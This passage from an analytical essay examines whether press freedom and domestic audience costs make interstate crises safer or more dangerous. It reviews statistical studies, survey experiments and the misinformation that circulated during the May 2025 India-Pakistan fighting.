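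Targets were less likely to resist when the initiator was a democracy, though this result was statistically significant only when Schultz left out disputes that took place during the two world wars. In a policy dispute between two neighbouring minor powers that were not allies, a non-democratic target had an estimated 43 per cent chance of resisting a non-democratic initiator and a 34 per cent chance of resisting a democratic one. Changing the initiator from a minor power to a major one had about the same effect. The target's own form of government made no clear difference.

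Democracies might instead get less resistance because they choose easy victims. Schultz tested this by accounting for each target country's general tendency to fight back, so that a country that always gave way could not distort the comparison. The estimated effect of democracy shrank by about 30 per cent, a change he judged small enough to be due to chance. He acknowledged that the test could not rule out the possibility that democracies choose their moment, for instance by threatening a normally stubborn country when its army is busy elsewhere.

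Alexander Downes and Todd Sechser raised a more basic objection in *The Illusion of Democratic Credibility* (2012). They found that the datasets behind this research contain few threats of any kind, and few successful ones by democracies. If a navy seizes a boat or a patrol opens fire without warning, the other government has no demand to accept or refuse, so its failure to shoot back doesn't show whether it believed a threat.

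Other evidence supports them. In Schultz's own data, the initiator made no demand to change the status quo in about 27 per cent of cases, although his result did not change when he dropped these. In a thesis on how disputes escalate, Gokce found that about 40 per cent of disputes between 1993 and 2001 began with the use of force, without an earlier threat or display of force.

Downes and Sechser also objected to using military reciprocation to measure whether a threat succeeded. If Belmar refused to hand over the customs post but kept its soldiers in their barracks, Schultz's method would record no resistance, although Arvia got nothing. The method would record resistance if Belmar mobilised for a day and then handed over the post, even though the threat had worked.

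Downes and Sechser therefore used a dataset of explicit demands backed by threats of force, covering 1918 to 2001, to test whether targets complied. Threats from democracies succeeded no more often than threats from other states. This result seriously weakens the claim that open politics makes threats more effective, because their measure is much closer to what the theory is about. It casts much less doubt on the finding that countries with a free press have fewer disputes, which does not depend on how well threats work.

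### Why a free press may not be enough

The results may also be weak because researchers have put very different democracies into a single category. In an earlier article, Potter and Baum argued that leaders must constrain themselves twice to make a credible threat, first by allowing independent media to develop and then by making a threat that those media could later show to be empty. Slantchev (2006), in *Politicians, the Media, and Domestic Audience Costs*, also treats the media as a separate source that citizens can use to judge policy, because the leader and the opposition both have political reasons to mislead citizens.

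But nearly all democracies have a free press, so press freedom cannot explain why some of their leaders pay more attention to the public than others. *Looking for Democratic Constraint* (2015), the first chapter of Baum and Potter's book, gives the 2003 Iraq war as an example. In the month before the invasion, 29 per cent of the British public supported an attack and 52 per cent opposed it. The largest demonstration in British history took place in London. Tony Blair sent 45,000 troops anyway and kept forces in Iraq for years. Canada and France, also democracies with a free press, stayed out and cited opposition at home as a main reason. Italy and Spain sent forces but later withdrew them.

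Baum and Potter's explanation is that some democracies lack the strong opposition or widely accessible media that citizens need to restrain a leader. They use the number of political parties as their main measure of opposition, since more parties usually mean more potential whistleblowers. They admit that this measure can fail when there are so many small parties that voters cannot work out whom to blame.

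In a statistical study, *Looking for Audience Costs in all the Wrong Places*, Potter and Baum (2014) found that leaders of countries with both a strong opposition and wide access to the media made more successful threats, and that their targets were less likely to reciprocate. If this is right, Schultz's figure averages democracies that have this advantage with others that lack it. Downes and Sechser's objection that reciprocation is a poor measure of a threat's success still applies.

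Potter and Baum observe that journalists are least likely to challenge the government early in a conflict, when they depend on officials for information and the public is inclined to support its leaders. This is also a problem for the theory, because a foreign government most needs to know how much support a threat really has in the first days of a crisis.

### When a dispute gets more coverage

In *Media coverage and the escalation of militarized interstate disputes, 1992-2001*, Ross Miller and Scott Bokemper examined more than 300 pairs of states already in dispute and measured how much coverage each dispute received in *The New York Times* and *The Times* of London. The more coverage a dispute received, the more likely the target state was to escalate. According to Washburn (2016), in *Are 'wars of words' related to real wars?*, a University of Nebraska account of the research, front-page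 coverage further raised the chance that the target would use force.

Miller's explanation is that leaders lose more by backing down when people are watching. This fits Kurizaki's argument that a target finds it easier to give way in private. Miller's finding also gives the pessimistic case studies some statistical support, since it concerns disputes that have already started.

The main difficulty is that editors put dangerous disputes on the front page because they look dangerous. Miller and Bokemper tried to allow for this by modelling influences on coverage such as deaths, trade, the countries' power and American involvement. But an experienced foreign editor may notice signs of coming violence that these variables don't capture. The measure also records what readers in New York and London saw, which may differ from what the target's own citizens saw. For example, a dictator could appear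 on front pages in both cities while newspapers in his own country didn't mention the dispute.

Miller's examples give the theory mixed support. He cites Khrushchev, who lost his job after backing down over Cuba, as a leader punished for retreating in a publicised crisis, but Khrushchev did not face a free press. Miller also concedes that the theory failed for President Obama, whose approval fell less than expected after he did not carry out his threat against Syria.

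### More disputes for one country and fewer for the world

Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco approached the question through audience costs. Their model follows 179 pairs of countries over 180 months and classifies each pair each month as at peace, in crisis or at war, counting any attack as war. Each government chooses its action by considering what its rival is likely to do now and later. Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco estimated the audience costs that best explained the recorded behaviour, then calculated what would happen if one country's costs rose slightly. The table counts each pair twice, once for each country.

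| Effect of raising one country's audience costs | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| That country starts disputes more often | 81% |
| Its rival starts disputes less often | 84% |
| That country backs down less often | 78% |
| Its rival backs down more often | 75% |
| The pair is more likely to be at peace | 65% |

Higher audience costs make a country bolder and its rival more cautious, and in most cases the rival's caution outweighs the country's boldness. To take an invented example, suppose Arvia and Belmar each start four disputes a decade. If Arvia's audience costs rise, it might start five while Belmar starts only two, so the total falls from eight to seven. If Belmar's costs rise equally, each country starts one more dispute because of its own costs and two fewer because of its rival's, so each starts three and the total falls to six. A rise in one country's audience costs can therefore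 make that country more aggressive while making the world more peaceful. When Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco raised the costs of both countries together, the prospects for peace improved in 80 per cent of pairs.

Israel and Lebanon are an exception. In the model, raising Israel's audience costs made peace more likely, but raising Lebanon's by one unit lowered the chance of peace by about 10 percentage points. Higher Lebanese costs discouraged both countries from starting disputes, but the disputes that did begin lasted longer, by an average of three to four months over the range that Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco examined.

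It is less clear how much of this applies to the press. Countries with a free press had somewhat larger audience costs, but the overall correlation was only 0.13. The difference was larger among countries that were not autocracies, had no established rival and did not directly elect their leader, which made up about a tenth of the total. Their audience costs averaged 17 with a free press and 11 without one. Democracies with established rivals, including Israel, India and South Korea, had only moderate audience costs, perhaps because their voters give leaders more leeway against a familiar enemy. The mechanism may therefore be weaker in the long rivalries where it would be most useful.

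### Fewer crises, but possibly worse ones

The number of wars between two countries depends on how many crises they have and how many of those crises end in war. Suppose Arvia and Belmar both censor their newspapers and have ten crises in a century, each with a one-in-ten chance of becoming a war. They can expect one war. Now suppose that freeing both presses would cut the number of crises to four but double the chance of war in each, to one in five. They could then expect 0.8 wars. The optimists would then be right that openness reduces war, even though it also makes crises worse, as the pessimists claim. If the chance of war in each crisis rose above one in four, openness would cause more wars than it prevented.

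Results for fatal disputes are the best available evidence on whether free media prevent more fatal disputes than they cause, because they reflect both how often disputes start and how often they turn deadly. Choi and James found fewer fatal disputes where media were freer, as did Nord and colleagues. If free media caused even part of that difference, they prevented more fatal disputes than they caused. But a dispute counts as fatal after a single death, and most fatal disputes never come close to war. A benefit in border skirmishes might not extend to the rare confrontations that could kill millions.

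Crises involving open states might also look more dangerous than they are, because openness may prevent the milder ones. Suppose there are ten crises under censorship. Eight are misunderstandings that would end peacefully, and two are real conflicts, each with an even chance of war. If openness prevented six of the misunderstandings and changed nothing else, four crises would remain and the expected number of wars would still be one. The expected share of crises ending in war would rise from 10 to 25 per cent, although openness had not made any crisis more dangerous. A researcher who looked only at crises could easily blame openness for the increase. This matters less for Finel and Lord's argument, because they chose crises that neither side wanted to turn into a war and traced the harm openness did within each one.

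One result from Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco doesn't fit the idea of fewer but worse crises. They estimate that pairs of democracies were less inclined to go to war with each other but showed little sign of avoiding crises. This would mean that democracies get into disputes much as other states do but manage them better. The result concerns democracy in general, not the press. The sample also includes only pairs with at least one recorded dispute, so it leaves out the democracies that got along best.

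The statistics and the case studies may also differ because they concern different pairs of states. In Nord and colleagues' estimates, the risk is low when both countries have free media. Israel had a free press in 1967 but Egypt did not, so the statistics give little reason to expect that Israeli newspapers would have prevented war. Britain and France both had free newspapers during the Fashoda crisis and did not fight. But those newspapers played up hostile statements from the other side, which is hard to reconcile with Van Belle's idea that two free presses make confrontation less rewarding.

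The total number of wars over many years is the right measure for a country deciding whether to protect its press, and on that measure the evidence somewhat favours openness. A government already in a crisis is not helped by the disputes that free media prevented in earlier years. It needs to know whether publicity will make the current dispute harder to settle, and the best statistical evidence on that is a single study of ten years of newspaper coverage.

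## Survey experiments on how publics judge leaders

Publicity can trap leaders in the way Fearon describes only if citizens think less of a leader who makes a threat and then backs down. Past disputes are poor evidence of whether citizens react this way, because leaders who fear such a reaction avoid bluffing. Political scientists have therefore described hypothetical crises to citizens and asked what they think of the leader's conduct.

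### One crisis, two versions

*Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations* (Tomz 2007) provided the first direct evidence of these costs. Americans read about a country that sends its army to take over a neighbour. In one version, the US president says the United States will stay out, and it does. In the other, the president threatens to push the invaders back, then does nothing. The invasion succeeds in both versions, and no American troops fight. Tomz randomly assigned people to the versions, so the two groups should have had similar politics and temperaments on average. Any sizeable gap in their approval of the president must then come from the empty threat, and this gap is the measured audience cost.

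The political scientists Kreps and Roblin say such experiments are popular because they avoid problems common in other data. For example, random assignment lets researchers separate cause from effect, though only within the invented crisis.

Tomz found an audience cost under a wide range of conditions and throughout the population. It was especially clear among politically active citizens, who have the most influence on policy.

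*The Generalizability of IR Experiments* replicated the comparison in seven democracies in early 2023, with about 2,000 people in each. It used a simplified version of an American experiment by Joshua Kertzer and Ryan Brutger, which built on Tomz's design. Respondents rated the leader's performance from 1 to 7.

| Country | Approval lost by threatening and backing down |
|---|---|
| Germany | 0.91 |
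| Brazil | 0.87 |
| Israel | 0.75 |
| Japan | 0.65 |
| United States | 0.64 |
| Nigeria | 0.52 |
| India | 0.29 |
| All seven | 0.66 |

People in all seven countries penalised the empty threat, and each result is very unlikely to be due to chance. The average loss is noticeable but moderate, at about a third of a standard deviation, which would move a leader from the middle of the ratings to roughly the 37th percentile. Indians penalised the leader least, perhaps partly because they gave high ratings whatever they had read.

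Kertzer and Brutger's original estimate, from 451 Americans, was a loss of 1.36 points. The new American estimate is less than half as large, and the gap is about 3.5 times its standard error, so it probably isn't due to chance. It may have arisen because the replication left out the president's party, which the original had specified, or because the surveys took place years apart. Whatever the reason, anyone using the early experiments to judge how strongly a threat commits a president should probably halve the estimate.

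### When the cost rises

Tomz reports that the audience cost increases with the level of escalation, as Fearon assumes in his model. Trager and Vavreck point out that Tomz found a larger cost when a president backed down after fighting had begun, but no evidence that a display of force beforehand made any difference. They conclude that models like Fearon's, in which audience costs keep rising as leaders escalate, do not describe crisis bargaining very well.

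If they are right, a president who moves an aircraft carrier towards the scene gives the rival little new evidence of domestic pressure and is no more trapped than before. Both the hopeful and the alarming halves of Fearon's argument are weaker if the domestic cost of backing down doesn't rise as a crisis escalates. Trager and Vavreck's own experiment suggests that leaders still have some control over that cost through the language they choose.

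The usual measure also compares the wrong things for a leader who is already in trouble. It sets backing down against never having made a threat. But once Arvia's prime minister has threatened Belmar on television, staying silent is no longer an option, and the remaining choice is between fighting and backing down. Here are some invented approval ratings for two possible Arvian publics:

| | Stay out | Threaten and fight | Threaten and back down |
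|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious public | 4.5 | 4.0 | 3.8 |
| Hawkish public | 4.5 | 5.0 | 3.8 |

Tomz's method would give an audience cost of 0.7 in both cases. But by fighting instead of retreating, the prime minister would gain only 0.2 with the cautious public and 1.2 with the hawkish one.

Citizens may dislike a leader for being belligerent in the first place or for failing to match words with deeds, and Kertzer and Brutger separated these effects. When the replication did the same, the overall audience cost had the same direction in every country, but the reaction to belligerence varied so much that its direction differed between countries. The seven totals in the table are therefore a poor guide to how strongly each public would push a leader towards war once the leader had made a threat.

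*Commitment and Consistency in Audience Costs Theory* argues that if people object to inconsistency itself, they should also punish a leader who promises to stay out of a war and then joins it. The paper extends Tomz's design to these broken promises of restraint. The argument matters for the optimistic case because a government could then use publicity to reassure a rival. Belmar would have more reason to trust Arvia's promise to keep its brigades on its own side of the river if the promise were televised than if it came from an ambassador, because breaking a televised promise would hurt Arvia's leaders at home.

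The replication also tested whether citizens restrain their leaders from war, as Kant hoped. Respondents read about a country developing nuclear weapons and rated their support for attacking its nuclear sites on a five-point scale. Describing the country as a democracy lowered support by 0.18 points on average, about an eighth of a standard deviation. The effect was largest in Israel, at 0.33 points, and absent in India. It was weaker among people who cared less about democratic norms, and the Indian sample cared least about them. This reluctance to attack a fellow democracy is too small to explain much of the democratic peace alone.

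### Excuses that work

Leaders in Tomz's scenario back down without explaining why, which real politicians seldom do. In *When Backing Down Is the Right Decision*, Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz (2012) found that presidents lost much less approval when they said new information had shown the use of force to be unwise.

Similar excuses work in China, where citizens cannot vote the leadership out but the government still watches nationalist opinion closely. In *Can China Back Down?*, Kai Quek and Alastair Iain Johnston tested several justifications for retreating in a territorial dispute. Chinese respondents were more tolerant of a retreat when the government appealed to the country's peaceful identity, for example, or to the economic damage a conflict would do.

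In *Authoritarian Audiences, Rhetoric and Propaganda in International Crises*, Jessica Chen Weiss and Allan Dafoe report two experiments in China. Citizens disapproved more of inaction after an explicit threat to use force, which is an audience cost in a state without free media or competitive elections. But they approved of bluster, meaning vague threats that came to nothing. Approval also rose when the government justified current restraint by pointing to future success.

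The result for bluster supports Snyder and Borghard's argument that vague threats leave leaders a way out. A leader who can win approval with a vague threat and drop it without penalty has a strong incentive to make one. Leaders are therefore less bound by their threats than in Fearon's model, but rivals will hear a lot of fierce language that commits nobody to anything, which makes serious threats harder to recognize.

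According to *Is There a Trump Effect?*, earlier research consistently found that people of either party disapprove of a leader who puts the country's reputation for credibility and resolve at risk. This suggests that partisan loyalty is unlikely to protect leaders from such disapproval. The article asks whether the same holds for Donald Trump, who once boasted that he could shoot somebody on Fifth Avenue without losing voters.

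### Pictures the government did not release

An excuse based on new information works only while people believe it. Governments used to have a large advantage in convincing people because only governments had satellite photographs. Companies now sell these images to newspapers and research institutes, which can publish them whenever they like.

Lin-Greenberg and Milonopoulos (2021) argue in *Private Eyes in the Sky* that outsiders with satellite images can check a government's claims or reveal activities it has not acknowledged. They used survey experiments to study how commercial satellite images affect public support for leaders and their policies. The images shifted opinion and, depending on what they showed, strengthened or weakened the effect of similar information from the government.

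News photographs can calm an international crisis or make it worse, depending on whether the government has exaggerated or understated the danger. Suppose Arvia's prime minister calls off a threatened attack and says that Belmar's troops have left the border. If a newspaper prints photographs of an empty camp, the retreat looks sensible. If the photographs show rows of tanks, the prime minister looks weak or dishonest. Debs and Weiss warned that leaders become less free to be moderate when citizens can judge the circumstances for themselves, and commercial satellites give citizens more evidence to judge by. But such photographs could also undermine a prime minister who was exaggerating the danger to justify a war.

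In *Commercial satellites, not U.S. intelligence, revealed China's missile program*, an article for general readers, the two researchers lean towards the gloomier possibility. They warn that images which mobilise public opinion may keep pushing leaders towards more confrontational policies. The experiments support the claim that images can change people's minds, but they did not study leaders, so the claim about leaders is a forecast.

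Private satellites also undermine the practice that Carnegie and Carson describe, in which a government hides a rival's violation so that other states will not copy it. A government can withhold its own photographs, but a research institute that subscribes to satellite imagery may have the same view of the site and no reason to stay quiet.

### How much people mind secrecy

Kurizaki's case for private threats assumes that leaders can settle a dispute in private. If the deal later leaks, citizens may be angry about the secrecy as well as the concession. Myrick (2020), in *Why So Secretive?*, measured anger about secrecy.

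Opinion polls suggest that the public strongly dislikes secrecy. In a 2012 poll about stopping Iran from building a nuclear weapon, covert action was less popular among Americans than open military force. But a poll cannot separate dislike of secrecy from a suspicion that secret operations fail or involve dirty methods. Myrick's experiments, each with about 1,000 American adults in November 2018, held these other factors constant. In one scenario, rebels try to overthrow a dictator who tortures his people and threatens the region. The US government helps them, and either informs the American public or keeps the operation completely secret. Respondents rated the government's actions from 1 to 7, then learned whether the operation had succeeded and rated them again.

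The three experiments differed in the other information respondents might read. In the second, some respondents read that more than 80 per cent of the public opposed getting involved. In the third, those who read about a secret operation also read that military experts thought secrecy would not affect the outcome.

| Experiment | Secrecy, before the outcome was known | Secrecy, after | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
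| Basic version | −0.59 | −0.18 | +1.20 |
| Public opposition | −0.58 | −0.27 | +1.21 |
| Pointless secrecy | −0.89 | −0.50 | +1.19 |

Respondents disliked secrecy, especially when it served no purpose. But once they knew the outcome, success affected their ratings 2.5 to 6.5 times as much as secrecy did. In the basic version of the experiment, a secret operation that succeeded received an average rating of 4.18, compared with 3.18 for an open one that failed.

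Asking the same people twice might have exaggerated the importance of the outcome, since it was the only new fact the second time. Myrick checked this with a fourth sample who read everything at once, and secrecy mattered even less. Respondents objected no more to sending troops in secret than to sending money and weapons in secret, and they did not mind the secrecy more when told that the public opposed the operation.

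Success can greatly increase public support for a real intervention. Myrick cites polls in which average support for American intervention in Panama rose from 32 per cent before the invasion of December 1989 to 82.5 per cent shortly afterwards.

These findings are somewhat encouraging for quiet diplomacy. Citizens who forgive a successful secret war will probably also forgive secret talks that prevent a war. But the successful operations in Myrick's study gave Americans something they might want, the fall of a dictator. If Belmar's voters discover that their government has quietly handed over the customs post, they can still punish the ministers who agreed to it for the loss, even if they do not mind the secrecy. A private deal is safest for both governments when each can show its own public some benefit.

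The results also suggest that Tomz's scenario is limited because the invader wins whatever the president says. A president who backs down from a threat but still gets an acceptable settlement might lose much less approval than the experiments imply.

### Public and private threats seen from outside

In the experiments described so far, respondents judged their own side. *Audience Costs and the Credibility of Public versus Private Threats* (2024) instead asked 1,203 US citizens to estimate, as a rival would have to, how likely a country in a crisis was to stand firm.

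The study used a conjoint design, which suits judgements that depend on many things at once. Researchers describe each imaginary case as a list of features and choose each feature's value at random. One respondent might read about a country with a popular leader, a hawkish public and a private threat, and the next about one with an unpopular leader, a dovish public and a threat made on television. Researchers can then compare all the cases with a public threat to all those with a private one. Because the features vary independently, the others should balance out across many descriptions, so researchers can treat the difference as the effect of publicity. A simple experiment like Tomz's would need a separate group of people for every combination.

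Both kinds of threat made respondents think the country more likely to stand firm. Public threats did so more, but the effect was small. The effect of a public threat also varied with domestic conditions. The study considered how hawkish the public was and how unpopular the leader was, both of which could make backing down more politically damaging. It concludes that respondents found public threats credible because they expected the leader to suffer at home for backing down.

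This is the order that the audience-cost model predicts, and the reverse of what Katagiri and Min found in the White House's Berlin files, where private statements had the larger estimated effect. The two results may be compatible, because the experiment measures how believable a threat is once someone has read it, while the estimates from the files reflect how much of the threat reached officials. Everybody in the experiment read the threat, since it was one line in a short list, but officials in Washington in 1961 first had to pick a public threat out of thousands of broadcasts.

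Officials also have knowledge that respondents lack. An ambassador who has dealt with a foreign minister for years can tell an ordinary complaint from a warning, and an intelligence service may know whether the troops have ammunition. Someone answering a survey has only the features it lists, and may rely on the common-sense idea that breaking a public promise is embarrassing. American respondents may also assume that foreign politics works like their own, so their answers can't show how an authoritarian government would read a democracy's threat.

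Even if respondents found public threats much more credible, that would not show that these threats work better, because respondents did not have to decide whether to give in while their own voters watched.

### From disapproval to war

Tomz (2009), in *The Foundations of Domestic Audience Costs*, says that audience costs depend on attitudes, expectations and institutions. Citizens have to disapprove of a retreat, leaders have to expect that disapproval, and the political system has to make it politically damaging. The experiments are strong evidence on attitudes. Publics punished an unexplained retreat in every country the replication covered, and a leader with a reasonable excuse can often reduce the punishment.

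Survey experiments are much weaker evidence of how much backing down harms a leader politically than of whether the public disapproves. Respondents rate the leader minutes after reading about the crisis, while voters may not go to the polls for two years and will also be thinking about wages and hospitals by then. The scenarios also tell every respondent about both the threat and the retreat. Outside a survey, the opposition and the press have to bring the broken threat to people's attention, and Potter and Baum found that their ability to do this varies considerably between democracies.

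A loss of approval also doesn't show whether a leader would fight to avoid it. In the customs-post example, Arvia's government was trapped because it would lose 30 by retreating and 20 by going to war. If it would have lost only 15 by retreating, its voters would still have been angry, but it would have backed down. The experiments find that leaders lose something by retreating, but a leader's decision depends on how that loss compares with the loss from war. Trager and Vavreck come closest to making that comparison because they estimated approval for several crisis outcomes, including defeat. They estimate that a president might sometimes prefer a losing war, but this counts only the political losses, and most presidents presumably care about the dead as well.

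No survey can show that this pressure has ever caused a war. Evidence for that would have to come from private records showing that a cabinet wanted to retreat and believed its rival would accept a settlement, but fought because it feared its own voters.

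## Reports from recent crises followed in real time

Governments usually wait decades to release the records that would show whether a cabinet fought because it feared its own voters, so anyone studying a recent crisis has to rely on broadcasts, social media posts, official briefings and satellite photographs. These show in detail what the public saw each day, but much less about how leaders interpreted it.

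### Four days in May

On 22 April 2025 gunmen killed 26 people, nearly all of them tourists, at Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied any role. India suspended a treaty on sharing the Indus rivers, and Pakistan replied that it would treat any diversion of the water as an act of war. Fighting broke out on 7 May and ended with a ceasefire on 10 May. The Stimson Center's *Four Days in May* (2025), a reconstruction by the political scientist Christopher Clary, describes the crisis as the most serious military one between the two nuclear-armed states in decades.

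The table sets the main military steps beside some of what the public heard on the same day.

| Date | Military steps | What the public heard |
|---|---|---|
| 7 May | India strikes nine sites soon after midnight and apparently loses several aircraft. That night Pakistan sends drones into India. | Pakistani accounts post fake videos of the strikes. The Indian channel Aaj Tak passes off footage of Gaza from 2023 as Indian strikes. |
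| 8 May | India attacks Pakistani air-defence radars. Pakistan sends more drones that night. | Pakistan denies the first drone raid. Indian accounts spread stories of a coup in Pakistan and attacks on Karachi and Lahore. |
| 9 May | India attacks more radars. US Vice President J. D. Vance telephones Prime Minister Narendra Modi, fearing a dramatic escalation. | The Indian channel Times Now Navbharat announces that Indian forces have entered Pakistan. |
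| 10 May | India hits at least eleven military sites, and Pakistan fires ballistic missiles. Senior officers agree a ceasefire by telephone. | Pakistan's military spokesman says, without evidence, that six Indian missiles have landed in India. Both governments declare victory. |

Jency Jacob, managing editor of the Indian fact-checking site BOOM, thinks Indian audiences were fairly calm on the first day because officials had shown them pictures of the damage. In the Reuters Institute's *Truth is the casualty*, he says that Pakistani accounts posted the early fakes and that fakes from the Indian side surged a day later. Aaj Tak had already used the Gaza footage by then, but the wildest stories came later. Uzair Rizvi, another fact-checker, had examined about 70 misleading posts by the end of 7 May.

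Several Indian outlets reported that India's navy had attacked the port of Karachi, and illustrated the story with a 2023 photograph of a naval drill. Kiren Rijiju, a government minister, shared it. The navy later said that it had prepared to strike Karachi but never did. According to CJR, an American magazine about journalism, a writer for the Pakistani newspaper *Dawn* answered the claim by describing a meal he had eaten at a restaurant next to the port.

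Other channels announced that Pakistan's army chief, Asim Munir, was under arrest and that Islamabad had fallen. Global Voices (2025), an international citizen-media site, also cites a report that separatists had taken the city of Quetta. The *Washington Post* traced the coup story to a WhatsApp message that an Indian journalist received from Prasar Bharati, the state broadcaster, shortly after midnight on 9 May. Prasar Bharati says it investigated and found that nobody had sent such a message, according to the trade publication Storyboard18.

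Pakistani outlets and social media accounts also invented victories. They claimed that Pakistan had captured an Indian pilot, Shivangi Singh, and circulated AI-generated pictures of her in custody. Pakistan's military released footage of an unrelated event, which news agencies had to withdraw.

Khan, Raj and Khan (2025) give the fullest count in *Inside the Misinformation and Disinformation War*, a report for a Washington think tank that studies organised hate. They collected 1,200 posts from several platforms and looked closely at 437 from X. Verified accounts posted 179 of these, and only 73 of the 437, about one in six, carried a Community Note, a correction written by other users. An AI-generated picture of a ruined stadium in Rawalpindi reached 9.6 million views without one.

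Khan and colleagues conclude that verified users drove the spread of false stories. Their figures don't establish this, because 59 per cent of the posts in their sample came from unverified accounts, and the study doesn't compare how many people each group reached. They also found posts by searching for stories that fact-checkers had already debunked, so their sample can't show what share of all posts about the fighting was false.

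Corrections were rare and late. On 7 May Pakistani shelling killed Qari Mohammad Iqbal, a religious teacher in the Indian town of Poonch, and several Indian channels called him a terrorist commander killed by Indian forces. Global Voices' *Fake visuals, defamed civilians, and fabricated wars* reports that some channels apologised after a public outcry. On 28 June a local court still ordered the police to open a case against two of the channels. A rights group complained that Aaj Tak never corrected its Gaza footage or a later broadcast that presented an old video of Israeli air defences as live combat over Rajasthan.

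### Loyal channels and blocked accounts

Neither India's nor Pakistan's media were very free, so it would be a mistake to blame free media for all this. Reporters Without Borders had just ranked India 151st and Pakistan 158th for press freedom among 180 countries and territories. CJR describes how businesses close to Modi had made once-independent outlets obedient, and how Pakistan's government and army censored critical reporting.

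Both governments also changed their controls on social media during the crisis. India blocked more than a dozen Pakistani YouTube channels after the Pahalgam attack, and during the fighting it ordered X to block access in India to about 8,000 accounts, some of them Kashmiri or Indian. X complied but called the order censorship. Pakistan lifted its long-standing ban on X, which the Pakistani broadcaster Samaa described as part of a strategy to counter India's account of events. Loosening control can evidently serve much the same purpose as tightening it.

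The Wire, an independent Indian news site, went offline for about a day after it reported Pakistan's claim to have shot down a French-made Indian jet. It got back online by deleting the article. The claim was probably true, since *Washington Post* journalists identified the wreckage of a French-made Rafale, which Pakistan does not fly.

An essay in South Asian Voices, an online magazine on the region's security, argues that censorship in both countries created an echo chamber where propaganda went largely unchallenged. This is plausible for India, where the blocking affected some of the people most likely to contradict the television channels. But censorship was not the only cause. Jacob says channels were short of official information and under pressure from millions of excited viewers. The government issued corrections, which several outlets ignored, and its Home Ministry warned broadcasters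 against dramatising the conflict.

It is disputed how far officials encouraged the false stories. An Indian security official told the *Washington Post* anonymously that spreading misinformation had been a deliberate tactic that backfired. The media critic Manisha Pande, quoted in The Express Tribune's *Indian media exposed for spreading misinformation amid Pakistan-India tensions*, called the situation a "Frankenstein's monster". The comparison fits the evidence fairly well, since channels that had long pleased the government later embarrassed it.

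### A marketplace of ideas with weak rules

In *Nationalism and the Marketplace of Ideas* (1996), Jack Snyder and Karen Ballentine gave the classic account of how a partly free press can feed nationalism. They questioned whether free speech reliably cures nationalist myths. They argued that public debate, which defenders of free speech often compare to a market where true ideas beat false ones, can fail as markets do, and often does in countries that have only begun to democratise.

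In Snyder and Ballentine's account, politicians and their friends may still control the biggest news channels after a state loses its monopoly on news. Audiences may also be divided by nationality or politics, so that a myth and its rebuttal never reach the same people. And the country may lack professional editors, independent regulators and other institutions that penalise lying. Politicians can then gain by competing to appear the most nationalist. adambrown.info's *Snyder*, a set of notes on Snyder's later book about democratisation, explains that nationalism appeals to them because it wins popular support without giving the people much control of government. Snyder and Ballentine concluded that opening up debate before the institutions exist can make conflict more likely.

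Much of this was true of India in May 2025. Channels loyal to the government dominated television. India's blocking orders and Pakistan's older ban on Indian news sites left each public hearing mainly its own side. Viewers could complain to a broadcasting standards body, but only after the broadcasts had done harm.

India fits Snyder and Ballentine's argument poorly in other respects. It has held competitive elections since the early 1950s, so its problem cannot be the inexperience of a new democracy. Snyder and Ballentine also worried about the end of censorship, whereas India was adding censorship as the myths spread. Their emphasis on institutions still looks right, but those institutions would have to be independent of the government. *Media Policy Peace and State Reconstruction*, which argues for limits on inflammatory material in societies coming out of conflict, admits that somebody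 has to decide what is unacceptable. In India, the officials who decided removed a report that was probably accurate.

### Whether anyone acted on the coverage

Khan and colleagues say that disinformation pushed decision-makers into more rigid positions, and the essay in South Asian Voices warns that it could do so in future. Neither identifies a decision that the coverage changed.

Officials gave military reasons for their actions. An Indian air marshal said that India's leaders decided to hit air bases on 10 May because of Pakistan's repeated drone attacks. Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, told Reuters in an interview published by BusinessWorld that the strike on Nur Khan air base, near the capital, "left us with no option but to retaliate". Such statements are weak evidence of why officials acted, because a minister is unlikely to admit that television anchors influenced a decision.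 Dar's statement is also hard to reconcile with India's timeline, in which Pakistani missile attacks began more than an hour before India struck Nur Khan.

In the clearest example of false information raising tension, Pakistani army spokesmen denied sending drones into India on the night of 7 May, so when India retaliated the next morning, the attack looked unprovoked to Pakistanis. The chief spokesman said India had "lost the plot". According to the Stimson Center, some members of the Pakistani elite complained privately that their government should have hit back the night before. There is no sign that these complaints changed Pakistan's plans. Still, a freer press might have reported the first raid, which would have made India's reply look more like the limited response India said it was.

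The false reports about Karachi could also have done harm by alarming Pakistan's military. An Indian journalist close to the government wrote that Pakistani officers used the military hotline on the morning of 10 May to say they feared an imminent attack on the port. The Stimson Center warns that he may have got some of the facts wrong. Even if he was right, the Indian navy had prepared to attack Karachi, so the officers had reason to worry without the television reports. Pakistan's leaders could also easily check most of the invented stories, such as the claim that Islamabad had fallen.

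Confusion may even have made it easier for India and Pakistan to stop fighting in May 2025. *Unpacking the May 2025 India–Pakistan Crisis* (2026), a report from BASIC, a think tank that works on nuclear risk, stresses that the two countries have ended past crises when each trusted the other not to force it into a humiliating defeat. This time, both could tell their citizens that they had won. India would neither confirm nor deny losing aircraft. Pakistan claimed major damage to Indian air bases, although no photographs or satellite images have shown any. Pakistan had also agreed to seek a ceasefire before it could have known much about what its missiles had hit. The Stimson Center points out that after the attacks of 9–10 May, neither side could be sure "whose turn it was" to strike.

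This account is attractive, but American pressure, heavy Indian strikes and fear of nuclear war could also explain the ceasefire. The ambiguity about Indian aircraft was also fairly limited, because Reuters had reported three crashes on the first day, and India still agreed to stop three days later. If each government believes its own victory speech, ambiguity may have helped bring a quick ceasefire but left both sides with the overconfidence that Fearon warned about. That could cause trouble in the next crisis, a possibility that *One Year After Pahalgam* (Pervaiz, 2026) takes up in comparing the two countries' narratives.

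Reports like these cannot show how the four days would have gone with less or better coverage. A comparison with the 2019 crisis cannot isolate the effect of coverage either, because by 2025 India and Pakistan had new drones and missiles, and India was willing to hit targets it had previously avoided. Fact-checkers also set out to find false stories, so their work gives the impression that almost all coverage was false.

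### The buildings at Balakot

The earlier crisis is more useful for studying what happens when outsiders expose a government's claim. On 14 February 2019 a suicide bomber killed 40 Indian paramilitary police at Pulwama in Kashmir. India bombed a site near Balakot, in Pakistan, on 26 February and said it had killed a large number of militants at a training camp. Pakistan carried out its own air strikes the next day.

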